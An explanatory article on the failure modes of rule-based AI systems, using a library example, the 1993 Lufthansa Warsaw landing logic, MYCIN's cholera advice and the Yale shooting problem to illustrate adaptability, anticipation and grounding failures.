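# How rule-based AI systems fail: unseen cases, unforeseen risks and misread symbols

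## How rules represent meaning, and three ways they fail

A rule-based system, or symbolic system, is a computer program that makes decisions by applying explicit rules to symbols. The symbols stand for things outside the program, such as a patient, a payslip or a pedestrian. People write the rules, usually in the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this", and anyone who can read them can trace how the program reached its answer. Such programs became a main line of artificial intelligence research in the 1970s, when researchers built "expert systems" to reproduce the judgement of specialists. Benefit offices, hospitals and cars still use rules for many decisions, often alongside learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training examples.

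A rule-based system can fail because a programmer made a mistake. Other failures are harder to see because the code does just what its programmers wrote, yet the outcome is still wrong. In *The meaning of requirements*, the software engineer Michael Jackson (1997) distinguished programming errors, such as those in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, from cases where the hardware works correctly and the software satisfies its specification, but the system's effects in the world may still be disastrous. He was writing about software in general. Understanding this second kind of failure requires knowing how a symbol in a program gets its meaning.

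### Facts, rules and the inference engine

A symbolic system stores facts and rules, and a general-purpose program, the inference engine, combines them. Facts and rules alike consist of predicates. A predicate is a symbol that is true or false of a thing or situation, such as `member(ada)`, "Ada is a member". Take a lending library with three rules, in which P can be any person and B any book:

```
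may_borrow(P)   if  member(P) and not suspended(P)
suspended(P)    if  owes_fine(P)
owes_fine(P)    if  overdue(P, B)
```

The stored facts are `member(ada)`, `member(ben)` and `overdue(ben, atlas)`. A librarian enters the question `may_borrow(ben)`. The engine finds the rule that concludes `may_borrow`, replaces P with Ben, and checks the rule's two conditions. The first, `member(ben)`, is a stored fact. To check the second, `not suspended(ben)`, the engine tries to prove `suspended(ben)`. The second rule makes Ben suspended if he owes a fine, and the third makes him owe a fine if he has an overdue book. The stored facts include his overdue atlas, so Ben is suspended, the condition fails, and he may not borrow a book.

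For Ada, the search runs the same way until it reaches the third rule, where it finds no overdue book. There is no other way to derive `suspended(ada)`. The engine treats the failed search as proof that Ada is not suspended, so she may borrow.

That last step, called negation as failure, treats "not X" as true when every attempt to prove X has failed. It rests on the closed-world assumption, the convention that whatever the engine cannot derive from the stored facts and rules is false. The convention suits a railway timetable, since a train that is missing from the timetable does not run. But the engine gives the same answer whether Ada has nothing overdue or nobody has typed in her overdue book, and it cannot answer "unknown" unless the rule writers add that option.

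(This engine worked backwards from a question. Others work forwards: they match the conditions of all the rules against the stored facts, pick a rule that fits, act on it and start again.)

### What ties a symbol to the world

Those steps didn't depend on what `overdue` means, so replacing it with `q7` throughout would leave every answer the same. The meaning comes from grounding, the test or measurement that determines whether a symbol applies to the actual situation. The library's test might be that the due date has passed and no scanner has read the book on its return. If Ben put the atlas through the library's letterbox last night and nobody has scanned it yet, the test still classes it as overdue, even though the library has it.

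Jackson wants engineers to write such tests down as "designations", each of which pairs a formal term with an informal recognition rule. For example, he grounds `Mother(x, y)` as "x is the genetic mother of y". Plain "mother" would leave readers unsure about stepmothers and adoptive mothers, and "natural mother" would leave them unsure about surrogates. He rejects some everyday words as ground terms altogether. One is "flight" in an airline's system, because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight counts as a flight or whether two planes can fly one flight at the same time. No recognition rule is perfect, partly because general words have what legal theorists call open texture, and Jackson asks only that a rule be good enough for the world in which the system will operate.

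He distinguishes designations from definitions, which build new terms out of old ones and add no connection to the world. Of the five predicates in the library rules, only `member` and `overdue` are connected to the world directly. Any errors in those two carry over to the other three.

A failure of this kind contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. An indicator on the control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open, because the indicator registered only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve. According to Jackson, the mistake was easy to make because nobody had written down what "valve shut" was supposed to mean.

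### Three kinds of failure

An adaptability failure occurs when a system meets a situation its rules do not fit, cannot revise them, and answers wrongly or not at all. The situation is often a corner case, a rare combination of conditions that the rule writers did not consider. Engineers call a system brittle when its performance drops sharply just outside the conditions the rule writers had in mind. A failure is one of adaptability if the rules would still have given a wrong answer, or none, had every symbol carried its proper meaning.

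In an anticipation failure, the system cannot represent or look for the harm, so it takes no precaution against it. The test for this failure is whether any symbol in the system stood for the harm that happened.

Misinterpretation occurs when a system applies a symbol correctly by its own test, but the symbol lacks the meaning that its authors or users intended. This happened with Ben's atlas. Readers can recognize this failure by checking whether the test's result differs from the facts.

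These names are handy for sorting failures, but they are not an established taxonomy, and a single accident can fall under all of them. Engineers have classified failures differently. Letier's textbook chapter *Requirements Errors* sorts them by whether the developers misunderstood what people wanted, made wrong assumptions about the world, or reasoned incorrectly from those assumptions to the design.

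### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw, hit an embankment and caught fire. One crew member and one passenger died. The aircraft's builders did not call its landing logic artificial intelligence, but it makes a good first case because the whole rule fits into three lines, which is rarely true of systems sold as AI.

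The rule stands in the official inquiry, Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). It governs two devices. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wing, destroy its lift and so press the wheels onto the runway. Thrust reversers turn the push of the engines forwards. Neither should open in the air, so the software keeps both locked until certain "on ground" conditions hold:

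```
spoilers_extend    if  spoilers_selected and both_struts_compressed
spoilers_extend    if  spoilers_selected and both_wheels_above_72_knots
reversers_deploy   if  reversers_selected and both_struts_compressed
```

The struts are the shock absorbers of the two main landing legs, and it takes a load of at least 6,300 kg to compress one. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, which the inquiry's technical description gives as a reference speed calculated by the brake computer and its narrative gives as a wheel speed of 72 knots. Plain statements of such logic are hard to find. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin rewrote the crew manual's account of the A320 brakes as diagrams of conditions and actions, and reported that this helped to identify ambiguities and omissions.

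On the approach the tower warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change of wind that can rob an aircraft of airspeed and therefore of lift. Pilots who get this warning often fly faster to keep a reserve, Ladkin explains in a note to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*; if the loss of airspeed never comes, they land fast, with wings that still carry much of the weight. The Lufthansa crew added about 20 knots. They also had a tailwind, and the pilot banked to the right against the crosswind, so that the right main wheels came down first. The flight recorder gives the rest:

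| Time | Metres from start of runway | Ground speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 | 170 | Right main gear touches down |
| 15:33:51 | 1,028 | 164 | Nose gear touches down |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 | 164 | Crew sets reverser levers to full |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 | 154 | Left main gear registers contact; software unlocks both devices |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 | 148 | Spoilers fully extended |
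| 15:34:02 | 1,900 | 132 | Reversers at full power |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 | 72 | Aircraft leaves the runway |

At 15:33:52, the right strut has compressed but the left has not, so `both_struts_compressed` is false and the reversers stay shut. Wheel speed can also trigger the spoilers, but only if the wheels on both main gears are turning fast enough, and the left wheels are too slow, so no rule fires. The lock works like a closed-world assumption, in that the software treats the aircraft as flying until it can establish that the aircraft is on the ground. About nine seconds passed between the first contact and the release of the lock.

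### Domain, specification and requirement

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for, has a formula that locates the trouble:

D, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, a condition people want to hold in the world. S is the specification, which describes how the machine should behave in terms of the signals it can receive and send. D is the set of domain assumptions, statements about the world that hold whatever the machine does. The sign in the middle means "entail", so one must be able to deduce R from D and S alone. Jackson writes E, for environment, in place of D. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call the formula the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula, after Jackson and his collaborator Pamela Zave.

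D is needed because a machine can rarely detect what people care about. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, gives the example of a door that should admit only authorised staff. The lock can check a password but not authority, so the specification says that a valid password opens the door. For this to satisfy the requirement, we must assume that authorised people remember their passwords and keep them secret. That may be true in an office, but in a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them, the lock would meet its specification and still admit unauthorised people.

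For Warsaw, the three parts are roughly as follows. R is that the spoilers and reversers operate without delay once the aircraft has landed and the crew has selected them. S is the three rules above. D is that each main strut promptly carries at least 6,300 kg once the aircraft has landed. R follows from S and D, because if D holds, both struts compress, the conditions in S are met, and the devices open.

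The software met its specification, S. It kept the devices locked while the conditions for release were false and released them when the left strut registered compression. The Warsaw commission found the aircraft serviceable. The requirement, R, failed even though no component had broken, because the assumption about the world, D, was false for nine seconds. A valid deduction of R from S and D guarantees R only when both S and D are true.

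In Letier's simplified account, D was false because the wheels skidded on the wet runway and did not turn. The commission also thought the tyres were riding on water, probably from the start, but it attributed the delay to lift and bank. Compressing the two struts takes a combined load of 12,600 kg, about a fifth of the aircraft's landing weight of 58,884 kg. At that speed the wings were still carrying too much of the aircraft's weight, and the commission concluded that the left strut could compress only once airspeed had fallen to 136 knots. Spoilers put weight on the wheels by reducing the wings' lift, but on this landing the rule kept them from deploying until enough weight was already on the wheels.

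Assumptions of this kind are written in the same way as laws of nature, but they are less reliable. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde calls such assumptions domain hypotheses and says they should not be expected to hold in every case. His running example is an electronic handbrake that releases when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator to set off. An engine also speeds up when the air conditioning starts, so the handbrake can release when the driver does not want to move.

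The London Ambulance Service had a failure similar to Warsaw's when it switched to computer dispatch in October 1992, and one ambulance took 11 hours to arrive. The inquiry that Letier quotes concluded that "the computer system itself did not fail in a technical sense". The design assumed, among other things, that ambulance crews would signal their arrival on a terminal and that call takers would enter the right location. Many of its assumptions proved wrong. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, argues that much of what makes software fit for its purpose is tacit knowledge that never reaches the written requirement. If so, more careful specification helps only up to a point.

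### The landing under the three questions

From 15:33:48 the right main wheels were on the runway, soon followed by the nose wheels, and the pilot was already trying to brake, but the test for "on ground" came out false throughout. The test is defensible, because an aircraft on one main leg with its wings still lifting has not quite landed, and raising the spoilers at that moment carries its own danger. But the same symbol marked both when it was safe to destroy the lift and when the aircraft needed to stop. On an ordinary landing these moments nearly coincide, so nobody has to distinguish them. The crew misread the situation in the opposite direction, because the bounce of the right gear gave them the impression that both legs were down.

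Even if the symbols had been perfect, with separate ones for "one leg down" and "both legs down", the three rules would still not have covered an aircraft on one leg at 170 knots, so this was also an adaptability failure. The system also had no fallback rule for what to do when normal operation fails or is uncertain. The commission found that the crew could not override the lock even in an emergency, and recommended that Airbus study a way to let them. People can revise such logic when the software cannot, but they do so slowly. In August 1996 a French airworthiness directive, Direction Générale de l'Aviation Civile's *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)*, addressed a new spoiler function on A320 and A321 aircraft, and an article in Airbus' *Safety First* (2010) described how the spoiler logic had evolved.

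The aircraft overran the runway, but no symbol in the three rules represents the runway that remains, so they produce the same output with 2,000 metres ahead as with 200. This may not be an anticipation failure of the software, since the designers could reasonably reply that stopping distance was the pilots' responsibility. But the pilots had poor support for it, because the operations manual explained how to correct the landing distance for icing or an automatic landing but not for the extra 20 knots it allowed in windshear.

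The commission attributed the accident to the crew's decisions. The tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots against a limit of 10, the cockpit display showed it, and the crew could still have aborted the landing. The commission treated the aircraft's design as a secondary factor that limited what the crew could do. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, warned that without figures nobody can judge whether the software's behaviour mattered in a crash.

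The inquiry's figures allow a rough estimate of whether the aircraft could have stopped without the lock. It used 755 metres of runway between first contact and the release of the devices, and would have needed about 310 metres more runway to stop. If the devices had unlocked at first contact, the aircraft would have needed some 1,820 metres to stop from 170 knots at the recorded average deceleration of 2.1 metres per second squared. Allowing two more seconds for the spoilers to rise, it would have stopped about 30 metres before the end. But the crew set the reverser levers to full only four seconds after touching down, and that delay could easily have used up the 30 metres. Even with no lock, the aircraft might still have left the runway, though at much less than 72 knots.

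## MYCIN and the cholera patient

MYCIN, a medical program that researchers at Stanford University began in the early 1970s, had about 200 rules in its first version and about 450 later, compared with three in the Warsaw landing logic. It advised physicians on which drugs to give patients with bacterial blood infections or meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. In a blinded test, outside specialists rated its prescriptions slightly above those of Stanford's experts. But a cholera patient who received only the treatment it recommended would probably have died.

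### From a goal to a prescription

Like the library program, MYCIN has rules and an inference engine. The rules came from physicians, and *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) translates several of them into English. Under RULE037, if an organism's identity is still uncertain, and it is gram-negative (it does not keep the violet dye in a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and able to grow in air, then there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

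MYCIN's engine also works backwards from a goal, a method known as backward chaining. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, paraphrase the top-level rule: if there is an organism that makes therapy necessary, find the best therapy. To establish whether there is such an organism, the engine turns to the rules for identifying organisms, including RULE037, and from there to the stain. A stain is a laboratory result, so the program prompts the physician for it, then for the shape, and so on through 50 or 60 questions. If the engine cannot determine whether a rule's conditions hold, it ignores the rule. The library engine could stop at the first proof it found, but MYCIN's tries every relevant rule, because most rules supply only part of the evidence.

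MYCIN uses other rules to choose drugs for an organism. RULE060 lists five drugs against the bacterium *Bacteroides*, with clindamycin and chloramphenicol tied for first at 0.99 and tetracycline much lower at 0.28. RULE145 excludes several drugs, including clindamycin, if the patient has meningitis. For *Bacteroides* meningitis, that leaves chloramphenicol first, before the program checks for allergies and other reasons to avoid a drug.

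### Certainty factors

The 0.8 in RULE037 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and +1 (certainly true). When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors *a* and *b*, the engine combines them as

a + b(1 − a)

Suppose RULE037 supports Enterobacteriaceae at 0.8 and another rule supports it at 0.3. RULE037 leaves a gap of 0.2 between its value and 1, which represents certainty. The other rule adds three-tenths of that gap, so the total is 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.86. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total can never exceed 1.

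The project's retrospective chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, acknowledges weaknesses in this arithmetic. The engine stops pursuing a condition if the evidence for it does not exceed 0.2, a threshold the chapter calls arbitrary. Two rules at 0.1 each give only 0.19, too little to add an organism to the list of suspects, and the rule writers sometimes chose their numbers with that in mind. The formula also treats every rule as independent evidence. Twenty-one rules at 0.2 would push a conclusion past 0.99 even if they all rested on much the same observation.

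Nor are the factors probabilities. In probabilistic terms, a positive factor would approximate

(P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

which is the share of the remaining doubt about a hypothesis *h* that the evidence *e* removes. Evidence that raised a probability from 0.2 to 0.6 would score 0.5. But the physicians' numbers also reflected how risky it would be to leave an infection untreated, and the team conceded that its justification from probability theory was flawed. In practice rough numbers were good enough, and changing a 0.7 to a 0.8 did not upset the program's advice.

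### The blinded evaluation

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with human prescribers. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. For each case the researchers assembled ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had received, and those of five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program. The judges counted a prescription as acceptable if it was equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

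| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases in which most judges approved (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 each (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 each | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

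MYCIN beat the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, which is better evidence that it matched the specialists than that it surpassed them. The judges also disagreed. In one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin. The other four judges wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

MYCIN's success with a case of tuberculous meningitis is more informative. It selected drugs that would have worked against the patient's tuberculosis, while five of the nine human prescribers, two of them faculty specialists, chose drugs that would not have worked or no drugs at all. A physician has to think of a rare disease to recognize it, but MYCIN's engine checks every time for every disease that has rules. One clue in this case, a headache that had lasted a week before admission, is easy to overlook.

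### Two weeks of tetracycline

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1984) called expert systems brittle because they are hard to extend beyond their intended scope and usually don't recognize their own limitations. If a user entered that a patient had *Vibrio cholerae*, the cholera bacterium, in his intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy presumed that this would kill the bacteria, but he thought the patient would most likely die long before then.

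The advice omits the essential treatment for cholera, which is to replace lost water and salts. Cholera kills through dehydration, and the bacterium's toxin can cause up to 15 litres of diarrhoea a day, according to the clinical summary *Cholera*. According to the medical reference site FPnotebook, fluid replacement cuts mortality from 50% to 0.2%; Seas and Gotuzzo (2014), in *Vibrio cholerae*, put mortality under appropriate therapy below 1%. Tetracycline does belong in the treatment, though FPnotebook lists a three-day course. According to BMJ Best Practice's *Treatment algorithm*, antibiotics can reduce the volume and duration of the diarrhoea.

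MYCIN's design suggests how it arrived at its answer. The program had a list of 120 organisms and their sensitivity to each drug. If a user typed the name of a bacterium that wasn't on the list, it displayed "unrecognized response". MYCIN gave advice on cholera, so the name must have been on the list. Once the organism was known, the program only had to find a drug that worked against it. Tetracycline does, so the program had reached its goal and had no more questions to ask.

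MYCIN had no way to represent the danger. According to McCarthy, its variables could stand for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. His later essay *Concepts of Logical AI* adds that the program could not represent events occurring in time. A physician could have entered diarrhoea as a symptom, but MYCIN would have used it only as evidence about the organism. The risk of leaving an infection untreated had influenced the certainty factors, but each factor combined that risk with other considerations in a single number, so the engine could not recover what the risk was.

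In the part of the lecture headed *Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy went through what such programs lack, mostly with MYCIN as his example:

| Missing knowledge | McCarthy's illustration |
|---|---|
| Effects of events and actions | MYCIN cannot answer what would happen if the patient received penicillin, or when the patient might go home |
| Events that happen at the same time | The antibiotic kills the cholera bacteria while the damaged intestines lose fluid |
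| Objects in space | Probably unimportant for MYCIN |
| Knowledge about knowledge | Dr Smith knows about cholera because he specializes in tropical medicine |
| Other people's beliefs and wishes | A patient may refuse a bad-tasting medicine unless convinced that it is necessary |
| Everyday physics | A robot physician would need it |

He also wanted programs to reason nonmonotonically, that is, to withdraw a conclusion when new facts undermine it.

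The physicians who supplied the rules had most of this knowledge and had considered the effects of the treatments they recommended, but they put only their conclusions into the program. Clancey (1983), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, describes MYCIN's associations between data and hypotheses as a procedural form of underlying models of disease, which the rules do not spell out. The engine could therefore apply a rule but could not check whether the reasons behind it still held. In the terms of the Warsaw case, MYCIN met its specification, but the domain assumption that the patient would live long enough for the drug to work was false.

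MYCIN had few ways of detecting a case it couldn't handle. Its list of names stopped it at an unknown bacterium, but cholera passed that check. Its certainty factors measured how strongly the evidence pointed to an organism or a drug, and they could all be high even when the rules left out the most urgent treatment. *Major Lessons from This Work* describes a suitable problem for this type of program as a "closed world" with a bounded vocabulary, in which the program explains one snapshot of data. A cholera patient's condition changes by the hour. MYCIN had no rule for recognizing that a case didn't fit that description, so the user had to recognize it.

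MYCIN would not have needed common sense to give the right advice about cholera. A single extra rule, "if the organism is *Vibrio cholerae*, replace fluids", would have been enough. But somebody has to think of each such rule first, and even much simpler ones are easy to miss. The team gave MYCIN a rule that a male patient is not pregnant, but McCarthy still got the program to accept a culture of amniotic fluid, the fluid that surrounds a fetus, from a man.

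### The physician as a safeguard

McCarthy himself raised the main defence of MYCIN, which is that the physician will presumably know that the diarrhoea needs treatment and will look elsewhere for how to treat it. In the discussion after the lecture, printed with the section *Common Sense Reasoning*, a questioner argued that the patient is safe only if at least two of the program, the physician and the patient have common sense. McCarthy replied that the physician is supposed to supply the common sense, and that it was not clear whether MYCIN needed it too.

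This defence is good for cholera. Nobody at the bedside can overlook the diarrhoea, and nothing in the advice discourages the physician from giving fluids along with the tetracycline. Competent users can make a gap like this harmless if they already know the missing fact, notice that the advice omits it, and still have time to act on it.

Those conditions are harder to meet where the user most needs the program. Yu and colleagues thought MYCIN could be valuable to physicians with limited experience of particular infections. Such a physician may know all about dehydration but be unable to judge a list of antibiotics. The five people who failed to treat that patient's tuberculosis had a detailed case summary, any textbook they wanted and no time limit. If MYCIN had lacked its rules for tuberculous meningitis, they would probably not have noticed that its advice also left out treatment for tuberculosis.

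The program gave its users little help with this. The opening message in *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, from June 1978, offers advice on "infectious disease therapy", which includes cholera. Physicians could ask why the program needed a piece of information, and it would display the rule it was working on. That could expose a bad rule, but in the cholera case every rule displayed might have been sound, because the problem was a missing rule. Some of the experts McCarthy consulted thought MYCIN was far from usable outside experiments, because it could not recognize its own limitations. He suspected that this opinion came partly from programmers' habit of regarding their users as idiots.

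Brittleness also does little harm where mistakes have minor consequences. Schwartz and colleagues observed in 1987 that nearly all the successes of rule-based systems had come outside medicine, in jobs such as finding faults on telephone lines, where people can tolerate a missed fault more easily than a misdiagnosis.

### What the scores can show

The ten test cases were hard, but all were infectious meningitis, and the physician who picked them had confirmed this before MYCIN received any of them. *Major Lessons from This Work* later called the cases randomly selected, but the 1979 paper describes a deliberate choice, because a random or consecutive set might have been too uniform to challenge either the program or the physicians. Either way, the scores measure how well MYCIN chose drugs once someone else had established that the patient had a disease it covered.

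Ten cases is also a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, finding no missed organism in ten cases would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of up to 26%. Yu and colleagues acknowledged the small sample and pointed to several hundred other cases on which the program had done well. Further meningitis cases reduce the uncertainty about how well the program handles meningitis, but not about how it would handle cholera.

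The scoring would have been a problem even if the cases had included the cholera patient. The judges assessed only the choice of antimicrobial drugs, and one of the paper's two criteria was whether those drugs would be effective against the organism. Tetracycline is effective against *Vibrio cholerae*, so MYCIN's advice would have counted as a success on that criterion. To expose the failure, the evaluation would have needed patients from outside the program's intended field and a record of what happened to them. The team had meant to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did.

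## The Yale shooting problem and exceptions that cannot be listed

Once somebody had noticed that MYCIN had no rule for replacing a cholera patient's fluids, adding one would have been easy. But McCarthy thought that rule writers could never finish listing the exceptions to most everyday rules. From the late 1970s, he and other researchers tried to build the phrase "unless something is wrong" into logic. In 1986, two computer scientists at Yale University tested the new logics on a very short story about a gun and found that they could not establish that the victim died.

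### What an action leaves unchanged

The first difficulty concerns facts that a rule does not mention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules:

```
after painting thing X in shade K,   X has colour K
after moving thing X to place L,     X is at L
```

Suppose a red object is in the house, and somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. A person would conclude that the object is now blue and in the garden. But only its position follows from the rules for painting and moving, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour. To rule this out, whoever writes the rules has to add a frame axiom, a statement that a certain action leaves a certain property unchanged. This example needs one stating that moving an object does not affect its colour and another stating that painting it does not affect its position.

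In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which is how to state what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves alone. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so M actions and N properties require almost M × N frame axioms to say so. A household robot with 100 actions and 200 properties would need nearly 20,000. Some of these axioms would sometimes be false. For example, the axiom that moving an object doesn't change its colour fails if somebody moves the object into a pot of paint.

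### Conditions without end

The qualification problem is the difficulty of stating every condition under which an action works. The usual example, which later writers credit to McCarthy, is starting a car. Turning the key starts the engine if there is fuel, the battery has charge, the ignition works and there is no potato in the tailpipe. Drivers don't check the tailpipe, but a program that reasons by strict deduction would have to, because it cannot apply a rule until it has established every condition.

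McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of crossing a river by boat. People can do this, but not if the boat leaks or has no oars. Even if a rule includes both conditions, a critic can still imagine a passing hawk dropping dung into the exhaust stack of a diesel boat, or "some other event that no-one has previously thought of". Corner cases are therefore a problem in principle for written rules, because a list of exceptions can contain only what somebody has thought of, and extending the list does not make it complete.

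Three years later McCarthy took up a well-known puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. In *Missionaries and Cannibals* (McCarthy, 1980) an "inventive dunce" suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, though the puzzle mentions no bridge. When the questioner rules out bridges, he proposes a helicopter and then a winged horse. When told the proper solution, he objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat. Logically he is right every time, because the puzzle doesn't exclude any of these things. McCarthy considered it cheating to add a clause that nothing can go wrong with the boat, because people solve the puzzle without one.

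Some critics suggested assigning low probabilities to bridges and sea monsters. McCarthy replied that people settle on the normal reading before they think of such possibilities, let alone their probabilities. A program could reserve some probability for "anything else", but that would not identify what to check.

### Default rules and circumscription

Classical logic is unsuitable for this kind of reasoning because it is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. As McCarthy explained in *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, a proof from a small set of premises is also a proof from any larger set that includes them. In everyday reasoning, new information can remove a conclusion. If you know that a colleague has a car, you may plan to ask for a lift, then drop the plan when you hear that the car is being repaired. The library program also reasons nonmonotonically,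 because the conclusion that Ada may borrow disappears if a librarian enters an overdue book for her.

McCarthy wanted default rules, general rules that apply unless there is evidence to the contrary, and he wanted authors to be able to add exceptions later without rewriting them. In *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1984) he used a predicate `ab`, for "abnormal". Slightly shortened, his rules about flying are:

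```
not flies(x)     if  not ab(aspect1(x))
ab(aspect1(x))   if  bird(x)
flies(x)         if  bird(x) and not ab(aspect2(x))
bird(x)          if  penguin(x)
ab(aspect2(x))   if  penguin(x)
not flies(x)     if  penguin(x) and not ab(aspect3(x))
```

Things normally don't fly, but birds are an exception, and penguins are an exception among birds. The numbered aspects separate these exceptions, so a penguin's inability to fly does not make it abnormal in other respects, such as whether it has feathers.

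These rules yield few conclusions until something determines what is abnormal. McCarthy's method, circumscription, is to assume as few abnormalities as possible. If A stands for all the rules and facts together, the circumscribed theory is

A(ab, flies, penguin) ∧ ∀ab′, flies′, penguin′ [(A(ab′, flies′, penguin′) ∧ ab′ ⊆ ab) → ab′ = ab]

The first part requires the rules to be true. The second requires that removing any abnormality would make at least one rule false, even if we also changed which things fly and which are penguins. A model is a complete state of affairs in which the rules are true, and a minimal model is one that also meets the second requirement. A conclusion follows from the circumscribed theory only if it is true in every minimal model.

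Suppose Tweety is a bird. By the second rule, Tweety is abnormal in aspect 1. Nothing we know implies that Tweety is a penguin, so nothing forces an abnormality in aspect 2, and by the third rule Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, Tweety becomes abnormal in aspect 2 and the third rule no longer applies. Nothing forces an abnormality in aspect 3, so by the last rule Tweety doesn't fly. The new fact reverses the conclusion without changing any of the six rules.

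McCarthy noticed that the result depends on which predicates the minimization may vary. Every bird is abnormal in aspect 1, so if the minimization may also vary which things are birds, and the facts mention no particular bird, the fewest abnormalities result when there are no birds. He suggested specifying in a separate statement which predicates could vary, but admitted that this was "somewhat unsatisfactory".

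### Load, wait, shoot

McCarthy proposed to solve the frame problem the same way. Thousands of frame axioms would be replaced by one default, under which a fact that is true before an event stays true afterwards unless something about the event is abnormal. In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, Hanks and McDermott (1986) checked whether axioms with this default led to the conclusions their writers intended.

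In their story a person is alive, and then somebody loads a gun, waits, and shoots. S0 is the situation at the start, and S1, S2 and S3 are the situations after loading, waiting and shooting. In slightly altered notation, with s for any situation, e for any event and f for any fact, the axioms are:

```
1   holds(alive, S0)
2   holds(loaded, result(load, s))
3   if holds(loaded, s)
    then holds(dead, result(shoot, s)) and ab(alive, shoot, s)
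4   if holds(f, s) and not ab(f, e, s)
    then holds(f, result(e, s))
```

Axiom 3 makes a shot from a loaded gun fatal and marks it as an event that can end the fact of being alive. Axiom 4 is the default. No axiom gives waiting any effect, and Hanks and McDermott intended the wait to be a period when nothing of interest happens.

Ordinary deduction gives only that the person is alive in S0 and that the gun is loaded in S1. Everything later depends on what is abnormal. Circumscription cannot eliminate abnormalities altogether, because the gun is either still loaded in S2 or it isn't. If it is, axiom 3 yields `ab(alive, shoot, S2)`. If it isn't, being loaded failed to persist through the wait, which axiom 4 allows only if `ab(loaded, wait, S1)` is true. Every model therefore contains at least one of these two abnormalities, and either is enough by itself:

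| Model | S1, after loading | S2, after waiting | S3, after shooting | Only abnormality in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded | Dead | The shot ends being alive |
| Unintended | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded | Alive | The wait ends being loaded |

Working forwards in time gives the intended model. It starts by assuming that loading does not affect being alive, and that waiting affects neither being alive nor the gun being loaded. The gun is then still loaded in S2, and axiom 3 makes the shot abnormal. Hanks and McDermott reached the other model by working backwards. They first assumed that the shot does not affect being alive. By axiom 3, the gun then cannot have been loaded in S2. But it was loaded in S1, so the wait must have unloaded it.

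Circumscription gives no reason to prefer the first model. It rules out a model only if another model's set of abnormalities is a proper subset of that model's own set. Here each set has one member, and the members differ, so neither model is ruled out. Only what is true in both models follows from the theory, so we can conclude that the person is alive until the shot, but not whether they survive it.

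Sometimes a logic should leave a question open. Hanks and McDermott mention a standard example in which Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Nixon is both; it is hard to see how any logic could decide whether he is a pacifist. Those two defaults obviously conflict, whereas the shooting story has a single default that conflicts with itself, because assuming normality in one place forces an abnormality in another. Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes in Raymond Reiter's default logic and in McDermott's own nonmonotonic logic, and again when they represented time differently.

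Circumscription worked exactly as defined. `ab` was meant to mark events that change something for a reason, but circumscription minimizes all abnormalities alike, whether or not the axioms supply a reason for them. This is the same kind of misinterpretation as with the library's overdue atlas, except that `ab` was supposed to represent the idea of normality itself.

Small changes to the axioms can add further outcomes. *Temporal Projection and Explanation* (Baker and Ginsberg, 1989) studies a version with a third minimal model, in which the victim dies during the wait. Hanks and McDermott's axiom 3 excludes that outcome because it makes the shot abnormal whether or not the victim is still alive. A death during the wait would therefore add a second abnormality, and the model would not be minimal.

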